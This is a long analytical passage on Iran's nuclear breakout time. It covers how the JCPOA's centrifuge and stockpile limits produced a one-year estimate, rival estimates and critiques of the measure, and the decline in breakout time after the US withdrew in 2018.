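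Netanyahu drew his line at enrichment because he thought nobody could enforce one anywhere else. Iran could make a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that intelligence agencies might never find. Enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in large plants that other governments could see and bomb.

Negotiators had to decide whether it mattered more for Iran to give up 2,000 centrifuges or 500 kg of uranium. A threshold set at one amount of uranium was of limited use for this, but breakout time let them compare both concessions in days. A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that the concept had helped to structure the enrichment talks and sell the result, and that it became "an important political yardstick" for judging the deal.

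In November 2013 Iran reached an interim accord with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Shortly before, Albright's institute had estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, according to International Business Times UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The estimate assumed that Iran would use its whole stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Under the accord, Iran would stop enriching above 5%, dilute half of that stock and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*. In Senate testimony, Albright said these steps gained many months, but he warned that Iran could reverse all of them and that the gain in breakout time was far too small for the long term.

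The US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and the formula gives about the same answer. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges and had several times as much reactor-grade uranium as one bomb would take. Producing one significant quantity from 3.67% material takes about 1,460 SWU if the waste is left at the level of natural uranium. At 0.9 SWU per machine per year, 9,000 machines would need 66 days, or 79 days if they stripped the waste down to 0.4%.

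### Why a year

American officials came to demand a full year over the course of 2014. In April, Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that Iran was about two months from having enough material for a bomb. When they asked whether he wanted a year, he replied that even six to 12 months would be "significantly more", according to the Iran Primer's *Kerry: Talks Aim to Extend Breakout Window*. By October he was calling a year the minimum.

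*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traced the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Samore, who had left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore described a year as a compromise that the White House would settle for. He said a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the enrichment plant.

In March 2015 a reporter asked a senior US official why the negotiators had picked a year rather than nine or 15 months. The official first said the decision was so old that it would need looking up, according to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), an opinion piece hostile to the talks. The official then described a classified model that government laboratories had checked and whose details the United States had not shared with its negotiating partners.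 Such a model can be used to establish whether a set of limits gives a one-year breakout time, but not to decide whether a year is enough.

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the year was meant to allow time for an international response. Critics doubted that a year was long enough for any response except an attack. Chin and Lincy argued that new sanctions take more than a year to hurt, and quoted Goldston's view that no financial penalty would stop a government that had already decided to break out in full view of inspectors. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Derasat article by the former CIA director Michael Hayden, Heinonen and the analyst Ray Takeyh, pointed out that officials would first spend part of the year confirming the evidence.

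The critics were probably right that a year was too short for sanctions to work, since those imposed on Iran before 2013 had taken years to bring it to serious talks. But a year makes sense as the time needed to confirm a violation, warn Iran and bomb a plant whose location is known. It was also several times the breakout time the United States had estimated before the deal, and Iran was willing to accept it.

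### The limits

The parties agreed on an outline at Lausanne in April 2015 and on the full text, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna in July. It took effect on 16 January 2016. Its technical terms are in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*.

For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz. It had to store the surplus machines in a monitored hall there, along with much of their pipework and electrical equipment. It could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if the spares fell to 500.

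**Stock and enrichment level.** For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It had previously held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. During the talks, the political scientist Alan Kuperman had warned that Iran might keep large amounts as a solid and turn it back into gas within weeks. Including other chemical forms in the limit removed most of this risk, though some finished reactor fuel did not count. Iran had to dilute any excess or sell it in return for natural uranium.

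The Fordow plant, near the city of Qom, lies under a mountain, where an air strike would have trouble reaching it. The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium or keeping any nuclear material there for 15 years. Iran could leave 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in place, with 348 for making isotopes of other elements and the rest idle.

If Iran had replaced its 5,060 IR-1s with IR-6s, each delivering about 5.2 SWU a year by Goldston's figures, the breakout time would have fallen from one year to about two months. The deal therefore let Iran test its newer models only as single machines or in small cascades for most of the first decade. Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together afterwards so that the tests would not add to its stockpile.

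Iran had to fill the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. By the agreed figures, the fuel would contain about 1.1 kg of plutonium after a cycle of some 250 days, of which about 850 g (78%) would be plutonium-239. At that rate, producing one significant quantity of plutonium would take about five years of continuous running. Iran also agreed to send the spent fuel abroad and not to reprocess any for 15 years. Because the plutonium route was so slow, the breakout time was determined by uranium.

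Other limits affected weaponization time instead. Iran agreed not to produce uranium or plutonium metal for 15 years, and to give up, with no end date, certain kinds of weapon-design work, such as computer simulation of nuclear explosions.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The US government never published its model, but the permitted numbers are enough for a rough check. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Suppose that Iran enriches this to 90% and leaves the waste at 0.711%, the level of natural uranium. It obtains 6.7 kg of product and 196.1 kg of waste, and the work is:

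6.7 × 1.758 + 196.1 × 4.869 − 202.8 × 3.028 ≈ 352 SWU

One significant quantity is 27.8 kg, so about 21.1 kg remains. It has to come from natural uranium, which the deal did not cap. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, each kilogram of product takes about 193 SWU, and the full 21.1 kg takes 4,063 SWU. The total is about 4,415 SWU. The 5,060 centrifuges, at 0.9 SWU a year each, deliver 4,554 SWU a year, so the enrichment takes 354 days, or nearly 12 months.

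The same arithmetic can separate the effects of the two main limits. If Iran had cut its centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 but kept its large stock, breakout time would have risen from 66 days to 117. If it had kept 9,000 centrifuges and cut only the stock, breakout time would have risen to 199 days. Both cuts together give 354 days. The cap on the stock did more than the cut in centrifuges, although the public argument was mostly about centrifuges. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) explains why by citing the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work".

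The cap on enrichment level was just as important. If the deal had allowed the same 300 kg enriched to 19.75%, producing one significant quantity would have taken only about 490 SWU, which 5,060 machines could have supplied in less than six weeks.

### Rival estimates

The calculation above is sensitive to its assumptions. In the table, each row changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | Breakout time (months) |
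|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Each IR-1 delivers 0.75 SWU a year | 14.0 |
| Each IR-1 delivers 1 SWU a year | 10.5 |
| Waste from natural uranium leaves at 0.4% | 10.4 |
| The 1,044 machines at Fordow also enrich | 9.6 |
| Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s at 460 a month | 8.4 |
| Iran reinstalls 1,000 stored IR-2ms at once, at 4 SWU each | 6.2 |
| Iran reinstalls 13,000 stored IR-1s at once | 3.3 |

Much of the early disagreement was about how well the IR-1 centrifuge worked. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, gave a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. In a paper summarized in the Belfer Center's *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink*, he and Henderson warned that nobody outside Iran knew the exact figure and that the United States might be underestimating it. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author helped write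 the US fact sheet on the interim accord, answered that 1 SWU was a reasonable average. It argued that Iran had been trying to build up a large stock quickly, so it had little reason to hide what its machines could do.

Estimates of breakout time for the plant before the deal conflict less than they seem to. Heinonen calculated six to seven months for 9,000 machines, against the government's two to three, because he started from natural uranium, which takes about 5,000 SWU, while the government counted Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gave 6.8 months for the same number of machines, but elsewhere it assumed that each delivered only about 0.8 SWU a year. If it used that rate here too, it was counting roughly 4,000 SWU of work rather than 5,000, and its match with Heinonen's estimate is a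 coincidence.

Albright's institute calculated that Iran would need a year to break out with 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, limits looser than the deal's. If the 500 kg is hexafluoride, the method above gives only about eight and a half months. To take a year, each machine would have to deliver little more than 0.6 SWU, or Iran would have to lose months to set-up and breakdowns. The institute had spent years documenting the IR-1's poor performance, so a low figure would not be surprising.

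The amount of material needed for a bomb was also in dispute. Kuperman argued that it might be less than a significant quantity. If half were enough, breakout time under the deal would fall from 11.6 months to 4.6. The drop would be more than half because the permitted stock would supply a larger share of the product. Brookings replied that a state risking everything on its first bomb would want to be certain that it worked. In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Arms Control Association similarly expected that Iran would need a full significant quantity or more, since some material is lost in manufacture.

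The most important disagreement was over the centrifuges in storage. Kuperman called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would break the deal and still use only the centrifuges the deal allowed. Brookings accepted this but argued that thousands of centrifuges take a long time to install and balance, and tend to break if installed in a hurry. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the year after. Inspectors could hardly miss such an effort, and other governments would respond at once.

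In the past, Iran installed an average of about 460 centrifuges a month. If it began reinstalling IR-1s at that rate on the first day of a breakout, it would complete the breakout in a little over eight months, or in seven at twice the rate. The newer IR-2ms were a greater danger because 1,000 of them could nearly match the output of all the permitted IR-1s. Early detection would let governments use all of those seven or eight months to respond, but it would not restore the one-year breakout time.

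Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy the surplus centrifuges. Brookings thought this would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements for IR-1s that wore out. A legal factory would make it harder for intelligence agencies to notice the parts for a secret plant. This is a good argument for keeping spare IR-1s, but it doesn't apply to the IR-2ms, which Iran could not use to replace IR-1s.

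"At least a year" was therefore a fair central estimate for a breakout with the permitted machines, if set-up and breakdowns also took some time. It was not a minimum, because an efficient operator who reinstalled stored machines could have finished months earlier.

### Shortening the detection time

The deal let inspectors visit Natanz daily on request. The IAEA could install monitors that continuously measured the enrichment level of the gas, and electronic seals that transmitted their status. Under older methods, inspectors took samples and might wait weeks for laboratory results. If inspectors noticed a breakout within a week, other governments would have about 347 of the 354 days left to act. Before the deal, detection at the same speed would have left them 59 days.

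Daily visits to Natanz would not detect enrichment elsewhere, and US officials thought a secret plant was Iran's most likely route to a bomb. In the American Presidency Project's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Iran Framework Agreement* (2015), one of them said inspectors would therefore follow the whole supply chain and look for "any accounting that doesn't add up". For 25 years, the IAEA would track uranium ore concentrate from the mills to the conversion plant. For 20 years, it would count and number every centrifuge rotor tube and bellows, a flexible joint in some rotors, and monitor the machines that made them. A secret enrichment plant would need secret sources of both uranium and rotors, and each additional site would give inspectors another chance to find the program.

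Iran also had to buy nuclear and dual-use goods through a procurement channel for ten years. The deal's members reviewed each proposed purchase, and the UN Security Council had to approve it. A purchase of listed goods outside the channel was a violation whatever Iran wanted them for. Barnard and colleagues had argued in 1946 that a national uranium mine should likewise count as a violation regardless of its purpose.

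Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, provisionally at first, and to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. Under the protocol, a government can argue for months about a request to see an undeclared place. The deal set a time limit on the argument:

- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the agency's request for access to settle the matter.
- If they failed, the Joint Commission, which consisted of the deal's members, had up to seven days to advise on what Iran must do.
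- Iran then had three days to comply.

The Commission had eight members, and five votes were enough. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics objected that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. The delay could be even longer, because the IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, and that stage had no deadline. The objection is weak for a secret enrichment plant, because swipe samples could still reveal uranium and 24 days is a small part of the time such a plant would need to produce enough material for a bomb. It is stronger for weapon-design work that uses no uranium, which might leave no trace once the equipment was removed.

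### What inspectors found up to 2018

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first obligations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stock, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, stopped enriching at Fordow and taken out the core of the Arak reactor.

In its regular reports up to the spring of 2018, the agency found Iran's working centrifuges, uranium stock and enrichment level within the limits. The clearest lapse was in heavy water, which the Arak reactor needed. Iran's stock went over 130 tonnes twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. This did not affect the breakout time for uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first activities that the IAEA verified as exceeding the deal's limits took place in July 2019, 14 months after the United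 States announced its withdrawal.

These findings are strong evidence about Natanz and Fordow, where inspectors had constant access, but weaker evidence about the rest of the country. By 2018 the IAEA had not reached its "broader conclusion" about Iran, which would also have covered undeclared material.

### The expiry dates

Obama told his negotiators not to think of the agreement as lasting a set number of years, according to an official on the April 2015 call. Its limits would end at different times, and some would never end.

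| Measure | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz; main limits on centrifuge research | 10 years | January 2026 |
| 300 kg stock; 3.67% enrichment; no enrichment at Fordow; no reprocessing | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Daily access to Natanz; monitoring of stored centrifuges | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Surveillance of rotors and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
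| Additional Protocol, once ratified; ban on weapon-design work | No end date | None |

The one-year breakout time depended on limits on the number and type of centrifuges, so it would start to shrink when the first limits ended in 2026. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until the end of the tenth. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" at that point. In two years Iran could make 800 machines. If it then fitted them with rotors and each delivered 6 SWU a year, the low end of Holdren's range for Iran's newest models, they would outproduce all 5,060 IR-1s. Using the old and new machines together, Iran could break out in less than six months.

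Obama conceded the point publicly in April 2015. In Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), he said that "a more relevant fear" was that Iran would have advanced centrifuges in the 13th to 15th years, and that by then breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The State Department tried to take this back the same day. JTA's *State Dept. clarifies Obama statement on Iran's nuclear breakout time* reports that the department's spokeswoman, Marie Harf, said he had been describing what would happen without a deal. In Grabien's *Marie Harf*, a partial transcript of her briefing, she declined to give a figure for the later years but insisted that breakout time "would not be zero".

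Harf's explanation is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which Obama went on to discuss how much better the United States would understand Iran's program by those years. But he spoke three months before the final text, and its terms suggest a smaller decline than he described. If Iran kept to 400 advanced machines a year, it would have made 2,000 by the end of the 13th year. Even at 10 SWU each, the top of Holdren's range, breakout from the permitted stock would take about 80 days, roughly as long as before the deal.

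The larger drop in breakout time would come after January 2031, when the caps on Iran's enriched uranium stock and enrichment level ended. Iran could then legally build a plant big enough to supply one large power reactor, which takes 146,000 SWU a year by Holdren's figure. With enough reactor-grade uranium on hand, such a plant could do the enrichment work for a bomb in about four days, not counting set-up time.

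Obama's main reply was that the United States would be better off in those years than it was in 2015. After more than a decade of inspections, it would know much more about Iran's program, and a future president would have the same options, including force. The expiry dates support part of this, since surveillance of rotors would last ten years longer than the cap on centrifuges, and monitoring of uranium ore would last 15 years longer.

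However, monitoring and limits protect against different things. Monitoring centrifuge rotors and uranium ore makes a secret plant harder to build, and would have continued to do so after 2031. At a declared plant, monitoring can reduce detection time almost to zero, but governments still have no longer than the breakout time to respond. Once the breakout time had fallen to a few days, they could have learned of a breakout within an hour and still not had enough time to agree on a response.

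## The dispute over whether breakout time is the right measure

While negotiators worked toward a one-year breakout time, arms control specialists argued about whether governments should use the measure. They disagreed about whether Iran would ever openly rush to produce material for a bomb, and about what other governments would do with a year's notice. Few objected to the formula itself.

### The case for the measure

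Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, made the fullest case for using breakout time in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014). He accepted that no agreement could remove Iran's ability to build a bomb, because Iran already had the knowledge. An agreement could only deter Iran's leaders from deciding to build one, by making them expect early discovery, a long wait for the material and a harsh response. Breakout time measured the length of that wait.

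Analysts could calculate breakout time largely from things that inspectors count, and negotiators could use it to trade one concession against another. Einhorn cited estimates by Albright's institute that Iran would need six months to break out with 4,000 IR-1 centrifuges, 100 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20%, and 1,000 kg enriched to 3.5%. If Iran gave up the 20% material, it could have 6,000 centrifuges and 1,500 kg at 3.5% with the same breakout time. Negotiators could also write a limit in separative work units (SWU), which measure enrichment work. A cap of 3,600 SWU a year would allow 4,000 IR-1s or 900 of the newer IR-2ms. Analysts could also see that a cap on 3.5% material set above about 1,200 kg would hardly delay a first bomb, since that amount was already enough for one if enriched further.

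Einhorn judged how long the breakout time should be by what other governments would have to do in response. They would probably start by clarifying ambiguous evidence and pressing Iran in private, then go to the IAEA's board and the Security Council, and then impose new sanctions. These steps could take many months, and an attack would have more support if governments had tried them first. A year later, in Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, he called one year more than enough time to exhaust these steps before turning to force. But he had also written that there was no definite answer to how long was enough, and that a shorter time would do if Iran expected to be caught quickly and face severe consequences. He wanted Congress to authorize force in advance, which would have shortened the response time instead of lengthening the breakout time.

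Others thought the response would take much less than a year. Heeley and Gard (2014), in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone*, said a realistic reaction time was weeks if the Pentagon and its allies had planned ahead, and warned that the United States might lose the deal by insisting on a year. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued that American aircraft in the Persian Gulf could strike within days, so it made little difference whether Iran needed six, 12 or 24 months. Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014) said waiting for the Security Council would be pointless because Russia and China could veto any authorization. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, called a year "a totally arbitrary amount of time" in a Vox interview quoted by Iran Times, and complained that nobody said what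 governments would do with that time.

These critics were right about long breakout times. If the response is an air strike that takes three weeks to prepare, a 12-month breakout time is hardly safer than a six-month one. The extra months help only if governments would use them for diplomacy, or if the evidence is so unclear that they would need months to be convinced. The same reasoning supports the measure when breakout times are short. A fall from six weeks to one week would leave too little time to prepare that strike, even if inspectors noticed the breakout on the first day.

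### Secret sites

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that governments were measuring the wrong route to a bomb. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear work, and he wrote that none had brazenly tried to divert declared material under inspection. Iran built Natanz in secret and, after that plant was exposed, started another secret one under a mountain at Fordow. Acton thought secrecy was rational, because inspectors would very probably notice if even a small amount of enriched uranium went missing from a declared plant.

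He therefore wanted the United States to accept more centrifuges in exchange for more openness. Iran could let inspectors take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feed, and interview scientists without minders. He suspected that Iran's negotiators had more freedom to offer these measures than to give up centrifuges.

Lewis had the same priority. In the Vox interview, which his institute excerpted (MIIS, 2015), he pointed out that the IAEA had almost no access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. Inspectors would see machines that were trucked to Natanz, but not machines taken to a hidden site. He worried most that a state would secretly prepare material for many bombs, as he said Pakistan had, and that the world would find out only once it had an arsenal. He made the point again after the strikes of June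 2025, calling stealth the most important factor (Salem, *Iran's nuclear program will value "stealth, not speed," many facilities left standing*).

Acton's reading of history is too simple. In 1990 Iraq began a crash program to divert safeguarded reactor fuel, but war stopped it early. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and separated plutonium from fuel rods they had been monitoring. Both governments also had secret programs, and both turned to declared material during a crisis. Two cases out of six suggest that breakout is a fallback for a state already in a confrontation, which is also when other governments have the least time to spare.

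Defenders of the measure mostly agreed that secret sites were the greater danger. Brookings said so in its reply to Kuperman, and Einhorn had asked for monitoring well beyond the Additional Protocol. They replied that limits on declared plants also make the secret route slower. If Iran had a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-1s, each delivering 0.9 SWU a year, it could supply the plant with enriched uranium taken from Natanz. With the large stock Iran held before the deal, the plant could produce a significant quantity in about six and a half months. With the 300 kg the deal allowed, it would take almost 20 months and also require a secret supply of natural uranium.

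Limits on research also help. Einhorn wanted to restrict advanced centrifuges partly because a secret plant that used them could be smaller and easier to hide. But a government that relied on the one-year figure alone would not have known how much warning it would get of a secret plant, which American intelligence considered the more likely route. The deal's tracking of uranium ore and centrifuge parts went a long way toward meeting Acton's and Lewis's demands, but it gave politicians no simple number to quote.

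### Whether AI will make secret sites harder to find

How much this objection matters depends on how well governments can find hidden plants, which may change. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modeled a race between technologies for concealing weapons programs and technologies for detecting them. They expect language models to replace some of the skilled people a program needs, and 3D printing to make some large factories and imports unnecessary. AI can also help detection by searching satellite images and trade records for signs of hidden work.

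Their model gives concealment and detection a score each, and everything depends on the gap, which is the concealment score minus the detection score. They present the model as an aid to thinking, not a prediction, and all its main inputs are assumptions:

- Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20.
- Concealment improves smoothly toward a ceiling of 120. Its early growth rate corresponds to doubling every 36, 25 or 7 months, depending on how fast AI advances.
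- Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis.
- States begin secret attempts at a combined rate of 0.05 a year, which corresponds to ten capable states with a 0.5% chance each.

They then calculate the chance of detecting an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. In the "large upgrades" columns, detection improves by 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years, and also becomes more accurate. In the last two columns, the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its normal level as concealment gets far ahead.

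| Assumed doubling time for concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection is worthwhile unless AI advances very fast. If it does, they think governments would do better to restrict the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

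The inputs largely determine this result. Concealment can reach 120, but detection never exceeds 82 even with the large upgrades, so concealment will overtake detection if it grows fast enough. The starting scores, which nobody has measured, matter as much as the speed of AI. If concealment started at 30 instead of 20, the slowest case would give about 0.27 undetected attempts, slightly more than the middle case gives now. The fastest case also assumes that doubling what AI can do doubles a state's ability to hide a plant, even though the plant still needs uranium, machines and a building.

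The starting gap of −30 makes detection of a secret attempt almost certain today, which is hard to reconcile with the years Iraq and Iran spent on undeclared enrichment. The model also counts an attempt as detected however late the discovery comes, but a government that finds a secret plant after the plant has made the material gets no useful warning. Allison and Herzog mention Montgomery's more optimistic view that states will struggle to absorb new technologies, as they did with earlier ones. They answer that commercial AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it.

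### One bomb's worth of material

Another objection is that a significant quantity of uranium still has to be made into a weapon, and is enough for only one. Crisis Group argued that the real breakout time was at least twice the published one, because a test would use up Iran's only bomb. Graham Allison of Harvard and Gary Samore, who defended the one-year estimate against Kuperman in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, questioned whether any state would break out to make a single bomb.

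Kuperman replied in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that Obama had made the single bomb the focus of the debate by promising a one-year breakout time. He also described how Iran could use even one bomb's worth of material. It could expel the inspectors, wait until it might have enough, and then announce that it had a weapon and would use it against anyone who attacked its plants. Other governments could not know whether it was bluffing. This is a fair answer, though the bluff would be dangerous for a state whose enemies might attack at once.

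The strength of the objection depends on the stock of enriched uranium. Under the deal's limits, the first significant quantity would have taken nearly 12 months, and a second, made entirely from natural uranium, another 14. With a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, the second would follow almost at once.

Critics object that material is not a weapon. The usual reply, which Netanyahu gave in 2012, is that enrichment plants are the part of the program others can see and bomb. Even Slate accepted this, though it was critical of the measure. The reply justifies planning a response around breakout time, but not telling the public that a state is weeks from a bomb.

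### Estimates of weaponization time

Public estimates of the remaining work range from months to more than a year. Slate reported that the White House used figures of up to a year in 2014, while Crisis Group gave six to 18 months. The Arms Control Association cited former American officials who estimated about a year. It also cited a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years in total to build a bomb.

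Estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about what counts as a weapon. Crisis Group's range includes fitting a miniaturized warhead to a missile, which takes longer than making a crude device that a truck or ship could carry. A test adds months. Analysts also disagree about when to start counting. The largest unknown for Iran is how much its scientists could still use from the weapons research it stopped in 2003. Outsiders cannot learn that by inspecting centrifuges, and the people who know have strong reasons not to tell them.

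The Nth Country Experiment is often cited as evidence that weaponization is easy. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. One soon left, and another newcomer replaced him. The project was meant to show how hard it would be for another country to design a bomb. It ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible, according to a heavily censored summary that the government released in 2003.

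The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about basic design was no longer much of a barrier by 1967, but it provides little evidence about how long a state would take to build a weapon. The physicists never handled fissile material, made a component or tested a device, and they had technical support from a weapons laboratory. Their two and a half years also can't be added to a breakout time, because a state can do the design work long before it decides to enrich. The state would still have to manufacture the weapon under pressure, using people who had never done it before. Hymans's history of badly managed programs suggests that some states would find this much harder than the experiment implies.

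### Capacity and intent

A short breakout time doesn't mean that a government wants a bomb. Crisis Group pointed out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years and Iran had not rushed to build one. Lewis mocked the idea that Iran's Supreme Leader would hold off because the estimate was nine months and wait for it to fall to six and a half. The Arms Control Association argued, and US intelligence also believed, that Iran would decide by weighing the threats it faced and what it stood to gain or lose. The association concluded that governments should try to change those considerations as well as the number of centrifuges.

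Those who favored the measure could answer that capacity changes slowly and is fairly easy to observe, whereas a government can change its mind in a day. Einhorn's argument also covered intent, because a longer and more visible path to a bomb is riskier to choose. Iran's four years without a dash for a bomb are consistent with both sides of the argument. Its leaders may not have wanted a bomb, or they may have wanted one but expected an attack before they could finish it.

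Political scientists who study nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without having built one, treat it as useful in itself. In Allison and Herzog's summary, Vipin Narang distinguishes states that hedge, developing the technology under a civilian program while putting off the decision whether to build a bomb, from those that hide a weapons program or sprint openly for a bomb. For a hedging state, a short breakout time may be the goal. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that states can use latency to extract concessions, but only within a middle range, because others will not believe a threat to build a bomb from a state with too little technology, or a promise to stop from a state that is too close to a bomb.

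Latency can also endanger the state that has it. Matthew Fuhrmann finds in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that it can deter rivals and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. The Arms Control Association warned that talk of breakout creates the impression that others must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb, which can be used to justify a strike. Such strikes have had mixed results. Hymans thinks Israel's 2007 attack on a secret Syrian reactor set Syria's program back severely, but he shares the view that the 1981 strike on Osirak pushed Iraq toward a bomb.

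This research weakens the case for using breakout time to forecast whether a state will build a bomb. It also suggests that publishing the figure can affect how states behave. If other governments treat each month of lost breakout time as an emergency, a state that wants sanctions lifted can gain bargaining power by enriching a little more uranium, but this also gives its enemies an argument for attacking. The state can misjudge how much it can enrich before the risk of attack outweighs the added bargaining power.

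### A worst case read as a forecast

Most published figures estimate how fast a state could produce the material if nearly everything went well. A former American official, quoted in Slate, told the journalist Laura Rozen that experts usually describe a case "where Iran gets everything right the first time around". Iran Watch's *Iran's Long Nuclear Game, or How Iran Could Get the Bomb* based its theoretical minimum of a few weeks on a standard industry model of a mature commercial plant, and said the real time at Natanz, with its frequent breakdowns, would probably be twice as long. Readers rarely see such qualifications. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War Digestif Part 1* (2025), a blog post written after the June 2025 strikes, complained that people commonly use the timetables to advance policy arguments.

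Kuperman, by contrast, argued that the official one-year estimate was too long. He calculated that breakout time would fall from 12 months to six if a bomb used half the assumed amount of uranium, to four if Iran also turned a sixth of its solid 20% enriched uranium back into gas, and to three if it also reinstalled stored centrifuges. The final deal largely ruled out turning the solid uranium back into gas, but the calculation still shows that the official figure was not a worst case.

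Military planners have good reason to prepare for a fast breakout, because responding late would have such serious consequences. It would be more honest to give the public a range with its assumptions than a single number. The estimates are more reliable for comparing two sets of limits, because the same errors affect both estimates and partly cancel out.

Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* used a deliberately crude model to compare the 2015 deal with a later proposal under which Iran would have no centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Breakout would take about six or seven months under the stricter proposal, compared with close to a year under the deal. The time was shorter because by 2025 Iran could install about six cascades a month, each with some 170 machines that delivered around 6 SWU a year each. Every month of a breakout would therefore add about 6,000 SWU of yearly capacity,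 more than the whole permitted plant had in 2015. The result assumes that Iran has the centrifuges ready or can make them that fast. Outsiders cannot check this because the IAEA largely lost the ability to monitor centrifuge production in 2021.

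## From one year to about a week, 2018 to June 2025

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not restrict Iran's missiles, and he restored the sanctions the deal had lifted. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put Iran's breakout time at about 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association. From May 2019 Iran gave up its commitments in steps, which it reported to the IAEA in advance and offered to reverse in return for sanctions relief.

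### The estimates

The table gives the main public estimates, along with the IAEA's latest count at the time of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Eric Brewer, a former official of the US National Intelligence Council, gave the figure for 2021 in *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. Semafor reported Secretary of State Antony Blinken's July 2024 estimate. The estimates for 2025 come from Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2025) and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025).

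| Date | Breakout time | Source | Most enriched stock (kg of uranium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Coats, via Arms Control Association | At most 203 at 3.67% |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association | 1,088 at 2–4.5% |
| October 2021 | "A couple of months" | Brewer | 84 at 20%, 10 at 60% |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official, via Congressional Research Service | 182 at 20%, 33 at 60% |
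| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | General Milley, via Congressional Research Service | 435 at 20%, 88 at 60% |
| September 2023 | 12 days | Institute for Science and International Security, via The Algemeiner | 536 at 20%, 122 at 60% |
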